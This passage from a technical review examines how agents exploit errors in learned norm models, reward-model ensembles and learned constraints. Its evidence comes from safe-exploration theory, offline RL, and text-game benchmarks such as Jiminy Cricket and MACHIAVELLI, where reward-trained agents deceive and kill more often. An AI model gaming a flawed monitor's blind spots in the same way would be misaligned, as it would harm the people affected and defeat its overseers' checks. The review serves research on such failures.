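The guarantee does not yet apply, because C's true cost is 1 and its pessimistic estimate is only 0.43. C would still meet a limit of 0.5. Raising $k$ to 5 increases C's estimate to 1.03 and A's only to 0.10. Both estimates are then upper bounds on the plans' true costs, and A still meets the limit of 0.1.

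If the ensemble agrees about C, the adjustment adds the same amount to both plans, so C wins for every value of λ and $k$. Raising C's estimate to its true cost would require a $k$ of 97. A's estimate would then be 1.02, and the agent would have no acceptable plan.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a mistake

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly what disagreement leaves out. They study panels of models that score the quality of text, and the algebra carries over to norm models. In the simplest case, the error of model $j$ is $s + v_j$, where $s$ is common to all $J$ models and $v_j$ is particular to one, and all these parts are independent. Then

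$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

The shared error $s$ does not appear in the disagreement between models, and it limits how much error averaging more models can remove. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred models removes no more error than averaging two independent ones.

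Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores can recover the part of the error that all the models share. If the true quality of a response were lower by some amount, and every model's error were higher by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Five norm models that all give plan C a probability of 0.03 may therefore all be right or all be wrong. Telling which requires an outside source of labels or a further assumption. If the outside source is noisy, its noise looks just like a shared error. Two outside sources with independent errors solve this problem, and Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an exact automatic check with a separate model.

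Shared errors are common in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar mistakes. The problem can be worst off-distribution, where the estimate matters most. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks trained from different starting weights learned nearly the same function and continued to agree when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports a related effect in random forests, which average many decision trees. Disagreement between forests shrinks as each forest gets more trees.

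*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. When training steers every member towards the same best prediction, disagreement goes to zero even if the true uncertainty does not. In experiments, disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed constant. When each network instead fits a fixed data set perfectly, disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. So $u$ can be much too small or much too large, and multiplying it by $k$ does not make it a bound.

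### SafeOpt: widening a certified region

Research on safe exploration proves bounds by making assumptions about the unknown function. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the option with the highest value of an unknown function $f$, such as a patient's response to a treatment setting. It must never try an option whose value is below a threshold $h$. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of $f$.

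SafeOpt starts from a few options that people already know to be safe. A Gaussian process supplies a lower bound $\ell(x)$ on the value of each option $x$. The algorithm also needs a limit $L$ on how fast $f$ can change with the distance between options. It then certifies a new option $x'$ if some certified option $x$ satisfies

$$\ell(x) - L\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x') \ge h$$

For example, if the lower bound at $x$ is 0.6 above the threshold and $L$ is 2, SafeOpt certifies everything within a distance of 0.3. It then tries the most uncertain of the certified options that might be the best or might enlarge the certified region. The measurement tightens the bounds, and the process repeats.

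Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, SafeOpt tries only safe options and eventually comes close to the best one it can safely reach. If a better option lies beyond a wide band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt never finds it. In a test on recorded film ratings, where a below-average rating counted as unsafe, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. A standard algorithm without the safety rule soon made one; for one user, its fourth suggestion fell below the threshold.

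The multiplier on the Gaussian process's standard deviation plays the role of $k$, and the proof requires it to be valid. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the theoretical multiplier is often so large that programmers replace it with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. When the researchers fixed the multiplier at 2, SafeOpt tested unsafe inputs in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on a simulated function, but it tested none when they used a multiplier from a valid bound.

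That bound depends on a number that measures how complex the function is, given the kernel. (This number is called the RKHS norm and has nothing to do with social norms.) When Fiedler and colleagues supplied a value that was too low, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe, although the settings were meant to keep the failure rate at or below 1%. A value that is too high can leave the algorithm stuck in its starting region. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive the right value from realistic prior knowledge, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms relying on such a value cannot at present guarantee safety in practice.

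*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the number from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for a method of this type. Any such guarantee still needs some other assumption about the function, because a finite sample cannot rule out a narrow spike between the sampled points. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to drop the Gaussian process from the safety rule and use only $L$ and a limit on the measurement noise, which engineers can often justify from what they know of a machine. If both limits are correct, the method never tries an unsafe option.

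Many norms do not satisfy even this simpler assumption. In Alcaraz's taxi example, the violation label jumps from 0 to 1 as the speed passes 50 km/h, so no finite $L$ is valid. An engineer could apply the method to the speed itself, which changes smoothly. Such a quantity is much harder to find for deception or cruelty in text, where changing one word can turn a harmless sentence into a violation. SafeOpt also measures the true function at every trial. If its measurements came from a norm model with a blind spot, it would certify the violations there as safe.

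### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try anything new. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that can explore often adds a bonus to uncertain options, so that it tries them and learns. An offline agent subtracts a penalty instead, because it never gets to correct a mistaken estimate.

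*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows why the penalty is necessary even in a single-step choice. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and appears 10,000 times in the data. A hundred others have a true average of zero and appear once each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of those hundred estimates averages about 2.5, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate usually picks a worthless one. If the agent first subtracts four standard errors from each estimate, the good action scores about 0.46. One of the others would need an estimate above about 4.46 to beat it, which happens in fewer than one data set in a thousand.

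The guarantee for this case takes one line. Let $\mu$ be the true value of an action, $\hat\mu$ its estimate and $\Gamma$ the penalty. Assume that the estimate is within $\Gamma$ of the truth for every action. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest penalized estimate and $a^*$ is the truly best one, then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

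The agent loses at most twice the penalty on the best action. The number of poorly known bad actions does not matter, provided the bounds hold for them too. For decisions over many steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. The data need not cover every situation, but they must come from the environment where the agent will act. If they contain little of the best policy's behaviour, the penalty along its path is large and the guarantee is nearly useless. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in environments with a linear structure, no method can do much better with the same data.

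When a norm model is used in a weighted penalty, $\Gamma$ corresponds to $\lambda k u$. The theorem then bounds the loss in the combined score. This is a weaker guarantee than a bound on violations, because even a perfectly pessimistic agent may violate a norm if $\lambda$ is too low.

The theory usually assumes that the data record the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) infers the reward from people's choices instead, which is closer to the norm-model setting. Errors in that inference carry over into planning, so the penalty must also cover them. With a suitable penalty, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the loss. This guarantee still relies on a correct model of how people's choices reflect what they want.

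### Inverse reward design

A developer's written objective can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence of what the developer wants. They assume that developers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. In symbols, the probability of writing reward weights $\tilde w$ when the true weights are $w^*$ is

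$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\big)$$

where ξ is the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as steps on grass, and β measures how good the developer is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights.

In the paper's example, a developer writes a robot's objective with only dirt, grass and a target in mind, and the robot then encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written objective provides no evidence about that weight, and the posterior still includes reward functions under which lava is disastrous. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior, values each step at its lowest sampled reward, and chooses the route that scores best, which leads it around the lava.

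In simulated grids with 5% lava, this agent entered lava less often than one that took the written objective literally. It did so even when it received only raw sensor readings with no label for lava. Both agents performed much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and could mistake a lava square for the target. Similarly, a norm model that sorts behaviour into familiar categories could keep unfamiliar violations from raising the uncertainty estimate.

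The method also fails if the prior rules out the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a reward computed as a weighted sum of the terrain's red, green and blue values, which is unlikely to capture which terrain is dangerous. They also assume that the developer's mistakes are independent, so a developer with a consistent bias would produce misleading evidence.

### Caution and harmless novelty

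An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their agent would avoid "a giant pot of gold". If the three-plan example included a compliant plan D with the same task value, predicted probability and uncertainty as C, no choice of $k$ or λ could make the agent accept D and reject C. An agent that rejects C would therefore also reject D, which is worth 4 more than A.

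Strict bounds can be even more restrictive. Ma and colleagues admit that their theoretical penalty may leave no policy that meets the cost limit. In a grid with 100 situations and 4 actions, at 95% confidence, the agent would have to try each action about 13,000 times in each situation to reduce their uncertainty term to 0.1. In practice, they use a smaller penalty and adjust it using true costs from the environment, so the guarantee no longer holds.

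Better statistical methods can reduce this caution. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a penalty based on the most that outcomes could vary with one based on how much they actually vary. The second penalty is much smaller for actions with predictable results.

The main reply to the objection is that the agent can learn more. If people label examples of C and D, D's uncertainty might fall to 0.01, and D would then beat A at every λ. C's predicted probability would rise towards 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the developer such questions will be essential, and SafeOpt collects its own data at the edge of the certified region.

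This works only if the training data covers the kind of case the agent must judge. Young constructs an example in which all the training data comes from one region and the agent must predict an outcome in another. More data from the first region never reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from the second removes it. If a fraction η of the data comes from the second region, learning takes on the order of 1/η examples. The agent may therefore remain uncertain about plan D after a million labels of ordinary conduct, even though one well-chosen label might resolve the uncertainty.

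Choosing that label is harder if the ensemble agrees about a violation, because a system that requests labels only for uncertain cases will not request one for C. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Random checks of the trained agent's own behaviour would find C quickly, since an agent that has settled on C chooses it almost every time. Developers can then correct the norm model and train again if the agent is running in a simulator, but in a hospital the violation will already have happened.

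## Text games in which every violation is labelled

In a text game, the player reads a description of a place, gives a command and reads what happens next. Because the program contains every possible event, researchers can label the violations before any agent has played, and nobody gets hurt when an agent commits one. The labels can serve as an *oracle*, a source of correct answers that exists in an experiment but not in ordinary use. Researchers can train one agent with a learned norm model and an otherwise identical agent with the oracle. The difference between the two agents' violations is the effect of the norm model's errors.

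### A comic-strip classifier in three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues used worlds small enough to show where the norm model went wrong, even without such an oracle run. Their model was the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, which had correctly labelled up to 90% of the comic's descriptions, and 83% and 85% of those in two other collections of text. In Playground World, the agent gets ready for a team game and gains nothing by misbehaving. In Superhero World, it must stop a bank robbery, and beating an informant and shooting the robbers takes fewer steps than asking for information and persuading the robbers to surrender. In Clerk World, each time the post-office worker helps somebody, one of the forms stops earning reward.

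For any description of an action, the classifier gives two raw scores, $L_{\text{norm}}$ and $L_{\text{non}}$, for "normative" and "non-normative". Two of the agents multiply the task reward $R$ by these scores:

$$R' = R \times L_{\text{norm}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R' = R \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\text{non}})$$

The third uses policy shaping and applies the difference to $L_a$, its raw preference for action $a$:

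$$L'_a = L_a \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\text{non}})$$

When the task reward is multiplied, an action that earns no task reward still earns nothing, however kind it is. In Clerk World, both reward-multiplying agents learned to help almost nobody. The policy-shaping agent helped far more often, and its task score was about 40% of the highest observed. However, the policy-shaping formula works as intended only when $L_a$ is positive. If $L_a$ is −2 and the classifier's difference is −1, the new preference is +2, so an action that the classifier rates as bad becomes more likely.

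In Superhero World every agent eventually earned the full task reward. The unguided agent took the violent route, while the reward-multiplying agents almost always took the peaceful one. The policy-shaping agent took the peaceful route more often than not, and Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the classifier, which mislabelled some descriptions of peaceful actions.

Its scores were poor in general. People recruited online had written three descriptions of each action, and these are the averages over them:

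| Action | Normative score | Non-normative score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Ignore the meeting | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.130 |
| Pay attention | 0.331 | 0.208 | 0.123 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | 0.122 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Prompt a surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
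| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Making fun of others scores as acceptable, only slightly below paying attention. Shooting the robbers scores slightly better than prompting them to surrender. Walking south gets the worst score of any action in the three worlds. In Playground World, errors like these would be hard to see in the results, because Al Nahian and colleagues count as "normative" any available action that is neither on the shortest path to the goal nor a cause of failure. Under that definition, annoying a teammate would count as normative.

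The averages also obscure how much the results depended on the wording of the descriptions. In a separate test, Al Nahian and colleagues took the agent that uses the difference of the two scores and trained it on one set of descriptions at a time. With two of the sets, it strongly preferred normative actions in Superhero World. With the remaining set, the classifier reversed some of the labels, and the agent learned a mixture of normative and non-normative actions. The world, the task reward and the learning method were the same each time, so this is fairly direct evidence that a norm model's errors can turn into violations. But the test used only one small world and did not vary how hard the agent searches.

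### Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built a much larger test from 25 commercial adventure games of the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant event. Each harm to others has a degree from 1 to 3, with lying or trespassing counted as 1, theft as 2 and killing a person as 3. An agent's *immorality* is the sum of these degrees over one episode, which lasts up to 100 actions.

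The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs that experts wrote to collect the full score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent chooses among commands that a small language model suggests, using a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the points each command will eventually bring in situation $s$. The norm model, a language model trained on everyday moral judgements, gives the command an immorality score $f(a)$. The agent then ranks commands by

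$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which in effect bans every command the norm model flags. They set τ at 0.39, the value at which the model raised false alarms on 10% of acceptable commands along the expert walkthroughs. This step used the games' own labels, so the norm model had a little help from the oracle.

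The norm model was 63.4% accurate on a hard set of moral questions. Along the walkthroughs, it rated an immoral command as worse than an acceptable one 72.5% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. It read only the command, as a short sentence beginning with "I", with no description of the situation. Its input was therefore "I take the lamp" whether the lamp belonged to the player or to somebody else.

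Hendrycks and colleagues compared this model with an oracle that reads the labels. They also tried using both differently, by subtracting 0.5 points from the agent's reward for each action judged immoral.

| Guidance | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Oracle, policy shaping | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Classifier, reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
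| Oracle, reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The paper reports that the classifier cut immorality by 64%, but a fall from 3.13 to 1.90 is 39%, the figure the paper gives elsewhere for immorality relative to progress. The 64% may come from reversing the comparison, since the unguided agent's score is about 65% higher than the guided agent's. The paper also describes a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34%, but it is 26%, and reversing that comparison gives about 35%.

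The average also depends heavily on two games, Starcross and Moonmist, which account for about half of the total reduction. In Starcross, immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47, but neither agent made any progress in the game. The guided agent did worse than the unguided one in three of the 25 games.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting the norm model's probability without a threshold. Immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%. With γ at 10, a harmless command with a score of 0.1 loses a full point, so small errors on ordinary commands affect the ranking. A threshold removes that noise, but it also removes the penalty for every violation that scores below 0.39.

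### What the oracle gap measures

With policy shaping, perfect labels would have removed 3.00 points of immorality. The classifier removed 1.23 points, or 41% as much, and its errors account for the difference. Because the agent effectively cannot choose a flagged command when an unflagged one is available, most of the 1.90 points that remained must come from violations the classifier missed. It misjudged some of these, and for others it lacked the necessary information, such as who owned the lamp.

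With the reward penalty, immorality stayed at 1.26 even when the labels were perfect, so a norm model's errors cannot explain it. The half-point penalty may be too small to outweigh what a violation earns, and the agent learns about the penalty only by committing violations. The classifier's errors added a further 0.89. Hendrycks and colleagues could not have separated these two causes if they had run only the classifier version.

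The gap does not show that missed violations become more common as an agent searches harder for reward. Hendrycks and colleagues trained every agent for the same 15,000 steps, and the agents were weak. An agent that chose among the suggested commands with an untrained network had an immorality of 2.75, against 3.13 for the agent trained to score points. So most of these violations probably came from undirected play, and the pursuit of points added little. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an immorality of 14.12, so a competent agent would meet many more situations in which a violation earns points than an agent that completes less than 4% of a game.

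To test the effect of task pressure, researchers would have to vary how long agents train or how many commands they can choose from, with both the classifier and the oracle. If task pressure leads agents to exploit the classifier's errors, the gap between the classifier and the oracle should widen with longer training or more commands.

### GALAD and the reliability of the labels

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied the norm model earlier, to the commands that come to the agent's attention at all. Their agent, GALAD, has a small language model that suggests commands, and it learns to do so from records of other games. During that training, each recorded command $a$ in context $c$ has the weight

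$$1 - P(\text{bad} \mid c, a)$$

where the probability comes from Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. A command that Delphi considers 90% likely to be bad gets a tenth of the usual weight, so the small model seldom learns to suggest anything like it. The agent then trains for points alone. Delphi sees the context, unlike the norm model in Jiminy Cricket, and it need not run at every step of the game. But a violation that Delphi rates at 0.03 keeps 97% of its weight, and if it earns points, the later training will favour it.

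Harm fell from 1.48 with the Jiminy Cricket classifier to 1.26 with GALAD, a reduction of 15%, while completion rose from 3.39% to 3.76%. The paper's headline figure of 25% is the reduction in harm divided by completion, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues used the true labels as an oracle to shape GALAD's choices, harm fell much further, to 0.45. These scores ignore severity, so they are not comparable with those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

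GALAD did no better when a smaller model, trained in much the same way as Delphi, also shaped its choices during play. Harm was 1.33 with the smaller model and 1.26 without it. Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that the extra signal adds to training. The smaller model may instead have missed the same violations as Delphi, since similar models often make the same errors.

One of their comparisons comes closer to varying task pressure. They gave the Jiminy Cricket agent a better source of command suggestions, trained on more game records, and kept its norm classifier the same. Completion rose from 3.39% to 3.62%, and harm rose 46%, from 1.48 to 2.16. If the classifier still effectively banned whatever it flagged, most of the extra harm came from violations it missed. The theory predicts this for a wider search, but the new records also changed which commands the agent considered,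 and Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute the rise to a bias towards harm in those records. A version of GALAD trained to suggest commands that Delphi considers bad was more harmful (2.20) and less successful (3.49%), so greater harm did not always accompany greater success in the early parts of these games.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also checked the oracle's labels against other people's judgments. They showed each of 210 labelled scenes, with the 15 preceding turns, to five trained online workers. The workers considered 81% of the scenes morally significant. They agreed with the label on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but on the exact label, including its target and severity, only 24% of the time. The original annotators had agreed with one another almost perfectly on 42 scenes, but they were applying a shared rulebook, under which breaking into a house is bad whatever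 the circumstances. The oracle is therefore perfectly accurate only by the standard of that rulebook. Part of the oracle gap may consist of cases where the classifier differed from the rulebook and many people would have agreed with the classifier.

### MACHIAVELLI and steering during play

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a set of 134 text games with more than 572,000 labelled scenes. The player picks actions from a menu, so an agent doesn't have to invent valid commands to advance. The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, as well as the pursuit of power and reductions in other characters' well-being. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained for reward without ethical guidance reached the most goals and behaved unethically most often.

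Mujtaba and colleagues steer such agents during play by mixing in their classifiers' action probabilities with weight α. The table gives results for ten games. Violation scores are relative to an agent that picks actions at random, which scores 100. Each score comes from a run that aimed to reduce that type of violation.

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task agent alone (α = 0) | 29.7 | 142 | 162 |
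| α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 92 | 104 |
| α = 0.6 | 14.9 | 78 | 99 |
| Classifier alone (α = 1) | 11.9 | 65 | 50 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 34 | 30 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

Training had pushed deception and killing well above the random level, which did not happen to nearly the same extent in Jiminy Cricket. Steering reduced both, but even at α = 0.2 the agent lost about a third of its points, and at α = 1 it played no better than chance. Guidance during training sacrificed far fewer points. The benchmark's own "artificial conscience", which subtracts a fixed penalty for predicted harm while the agent learns, kept 27.7 of the 29.7 points and reduced total violations from 162 to 106. Steering at α = 0.5 reduced violations to 100 but kept only 15.6 points.

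At α = 1, task reward does not affect the choice, so the gap between the classifier and the oracle measures classifier error without task pressure. The gap is widest for unfair treatment, where the classifier's score is 90 and the oracle's is 23. That classifier found only two thirds of the true cases, and its published scores imply that only slightly more than 1% of its alarms were correct. The classifier for killing found 94% of the true cases, and its gap is only 20 points.

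Lowering α increases task pressure, and violations rise. The rise includes both violations that the classifier missed and flagged violations where the task agent's preference outweighed the classifier's judgment. Mujtaba and colleagues report the oracle only as a separate agent that minimizes violations. They don't report runs that mix it with the task agent at each value of α, which would have shown how much of the rise came from missed violations.

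Steering away from one violation can also lead to another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to fall when deception and spying rose, and vice versa, probably because lying is often the alternative to killing in these games. In some scenes, every option is a violation. The same classifiers can undo earlier training. When the researchers used them at α = 0.8 to steer agents trained with an artificial conscience towards violations, deception and killing rose to about the level of the unguided agent.

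*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty weight instead of fixing it, raising it after each observed violation and lowering it after each safe choice. This kept violation rates in MACHIAVELLI close to a chosen target while preserving reward. The method requires someone to observe whether each choice was a violation, which is easy in a labelled game.

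### Stronger players of the same games

Large language models now play these games far better than the agents of 2021 and 2022 did. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the 25 Jiminy Cricket games. The models received no training on the games and could return to any earlier point after a mistake. GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the checkpoints on average without hints. With the games' official hint booklets, it reached 70.0% and finished five games. Checkpoints are a different measure from the points that earlier agents collected, but the improvement is far too large for that difference to explain.

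The harm labels come from Jiminy Cricket. More capable models were not consistently more harmful. Without hints, Grok 4 reached 31.2% of checkpoints with a harm score of 30.4, while o3 reached 30.9% with a score of 18.7. When Phan and colleagues extended the runs from 500 to 800 steps, harm rose faster than progress. GPT-5's progress without hints rose from 37.8% to 41.2% and its harm from 17.2 to 26.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress rose from 23.2% to 25.4% and its harm from 15.9 to 39.8.

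Both sets of games have also become standard tests of language models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a public ranking of models by risk that includes MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests. These evaluations measure how a model behaves when its only guidance is its own training. They do not put a separate norm model between the player and the game, so they cannot be used to count the violations a norm model misses. The comparison between classifier and oracle therefore still rests on results from weak agents.

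## Engineering design problems with learned constraints

An engineer looking for the cheapest reactor that still produces enough benzene may have no formula for the output, only a slow simulation. A common approach is *optimization with constraint learning*. The engineer simulates a sample of designs, trains a model on the results, and has a solver (a program that searches for the best solution to a mathematical problem) find the cheapest design that the model accepts. If a design $x$ meets the true requirement when $h(x) \le 0$, and $\hat h$ is the learned version of $h$, the solver's problem is

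$$\min_x c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat h(x) \le 0$$

Here, low cost $c(x)$ corresponds to task reward and $\hat h$ to the norm model. The engineer can later simulate the chosen design to check whether it actually meets the requirement.

This setting isolates the effect of the model's errors better than text games do. Most of the game-playing agents were too weak to find many profitable violations, and some broke norms because the penalty was too small. A solver searches far more thoroughly and returns only designs that the learned constraint accepts, so any violation in its output is one that the constraint missed. The learned constraint also stays fixed while the engineer changes the objective. However, the constraints are physical. A simulator can determine whether a water pipe has enough pressure but not whether a remark is cruel, so the results apply to norms only by analogy.

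In the example closest to a human norm, Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) looked for the cheapest food-aid basket that people would find palatable (*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*). They generated palatability scores from 0 to 1 with a formula based on experts' advice, so they could calculate the true score of any basket. On baskets held out from training, their gradient-boosted tree model had a root-mean-square error of 0.08. On 100 baskets that the solver chose under different costs, its error was 0.50. The error of the most accurate model they tried, a neural network, rose from 0.03 to 0.23.

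### Conformal margins

The engineer can allow for such errors by adding a safety margin $\hat q$, so that the solver has to satisfy $\hat h(x) + \hat q \le 0$. This is a pessimistic estimate with the same shift everywhere. *Conformal prediction* is a standard way to choose the size of the shift. The engineer draws $m$ fresh designs at random, calculates how far the model underestimates each one, $s = h - \hat h$, and sorts the results. The margin is the $k$-th smallest, where

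$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil$$

and α is the error rate that the engineer will tolerate. With 99 designs and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest value. One more random design is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that its $s$ is no larger than the margin. The margin is then said to *cover* the design, meaning that $h(x) \le \hat h(x) + \hat q$.

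The argument works for any model, however inaccurate, but only if the new design comes from the same random process as the 99, and a design chosen by a solver does not. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* that coverage of random designs puts no limit on how often the chosen designs violate the constraints.

The proof uses designs with two features, $u$ and $v$, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is $u + v - 1 \le 0$. The learned constraint is $v - 1 \le 0$, which ignores $u$. The model therefore underestimates the constraint value by $u$, and for random designs the 90% margin is about 0.9. With this margin, the solver may choose any design with $v \le 0.1$. Only 5% of these designs violate the true constraint, since $u$ has to be above 0.9 for the sum to exceed 1.

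Now suppose the solver minimizes $\beta u - v$. It always raises $v to its limit of 0.1. If β is positive, it sets $u$ to 0, and the design is safe. If β is negative, it sets $u$ to 1, and the true constraint then equals $1 + 0.1 - 1 = 0.1$, which is a violation. The violation rate therefore equals the share of objectives with a negative β, which can be anything from 0 to 100%, while coverage of random designs stays at 90%.

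Raising coverage to 99% lowers the limit on $v$ to 0.01, and the solver still goes to the same side of the square. The design now exceeds the constraint by 0.01 instead of 0.1, so a larger margin makes the violations smaller but no rarer. Thind and colleagues get the same result with $v - \tfrac12$, which ignores $u$ but has an average error of zero, so the proof doesn't depend on a model that always errs in the same direction. The violations occur because the model misses something that the objective happens to reward, much as the Jiminy Cricket classifier could not tell who owned a lamp.

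### Violations in three simulated systems

A constructed example shows only what is possible, so Thind and colleagues also tested conformal margins on three engineering problems. The first is a methane reactor that must produce enough benzene. The second is the Williams–Otto plant, a standard chemical engineering problem, which must meet a minimum product flow. The third is Hanoi's water network, where the solver chooses pipe diameters and every junction needs enough pressure. They ran each problem five times, solving for 200 objectives in each run, and simulated the chosen designs.

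| System | Violation rate without a margin | Violation rate with a 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 0.488 | 0.485 |
| Williams–Otto plant | 0.366 | 0.352 |
| Hanoi water network | 0.507 | 0.485 |

The margins covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random designs, as intended, but made almost no difference to the solver's choices. In six of the 15 runs, violations were slightly more common with the margin than without it.

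Two features of the experiment make these numbers look worse than they might elsewhere. Thind and colleagues had trained the models to overestimate the constraint at most training points, so a small extra margin was enough for 90% coverage, and in two runs the margin was slightly negative. They also drew their objectives from five families, two of which are built to steer the solver towards designs where the model underestimates the constraint. This resembles the case where a norm model is most likely to miss the violations that increase task reward the most, but nobody knows how common that case is.

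A follow-up test on the two chemical systems avoided the second problem by using objectives with random weights that did not depend on the model's errors. The test covered six combinations of system, model and margin, with five runs of each. Coverage of random designs was at least 89.5% in all 30 runs, but coverage of the chosen designs was below 90% in 26 of them, and as low as 17%.

Solvers usually end up near the edge of what the model accepts, but general inaccuracy near that edge does not explain most of the loss. The solver picks out the places along the edge where the model is too lenient. Thind and colleagues tested this by sampling random designs about as close to the edge as the solver's choices. In almost every run where they found such designs, the margin covered the random designs better than it covered the solver's choices, by 12 to 70 percentage points.

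They also weakened the pressure directly by adding a term to the objective that pulled the solver towards a fixed safe design. They kept the learned constraint the same and increased the weight on this term. Coverage of the chosen designs rose, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. This is close to the experiment that the text-game studies lacked, in which only the task pressure changes. However, the added term also leads the solver towards a design known to be safe, so it does more than reduce pressure.

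A stricter margin helped but made the objective much worse. In the methane reactor, when the model was a formula fitted to the data, a 98% margin covered only 63% to 80% of the solver's choices. A 99% margin covered all of them but made the objective 20% to 26% worse than a 90% margin did. With a neural network, the 99% margin covered only 76% to 96%.

### The independence assumption in C-MICL

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, had earlier offered a guarantee for the chosen design itself. Their method, C-MICL, uses a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and widens the margin there. Each design gets an interval of plausible true values, and the solver accepts a design only if the whole interval meets the requirement. They prove that an accepted design meets the true requirement with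 probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The proof assumes conditional independence. Among designs that truly meet the requirement, those the solver can accept must be covered as often as the rest, and the same must hold among designs that truly violate it. Ovalle and colleagues concede that this assumption could fail if the accepted designs are concentrated where coverage is poor. The follow-up test by Thind and colleagues suggests that optimization does concentrate them there.

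The second half of the assumption has a deeper problem, because it requires intervals to cover the true values of accepted violations at least 90% of the time when α is 0.1. When the solver accepts a violation, the whole interval lies on the permitted side and the true value lies on the other, so the interval cannot cover it. The assumption can therefore hold only if the solver never accepts a violation, which is more than the theorem sets out to prove. Without the assumption, conformal prediction can still guarantee that a violation drawn at random has at most a 10% chance of being acceptable to the solver, but this does not limit how often the solver finds such violations.

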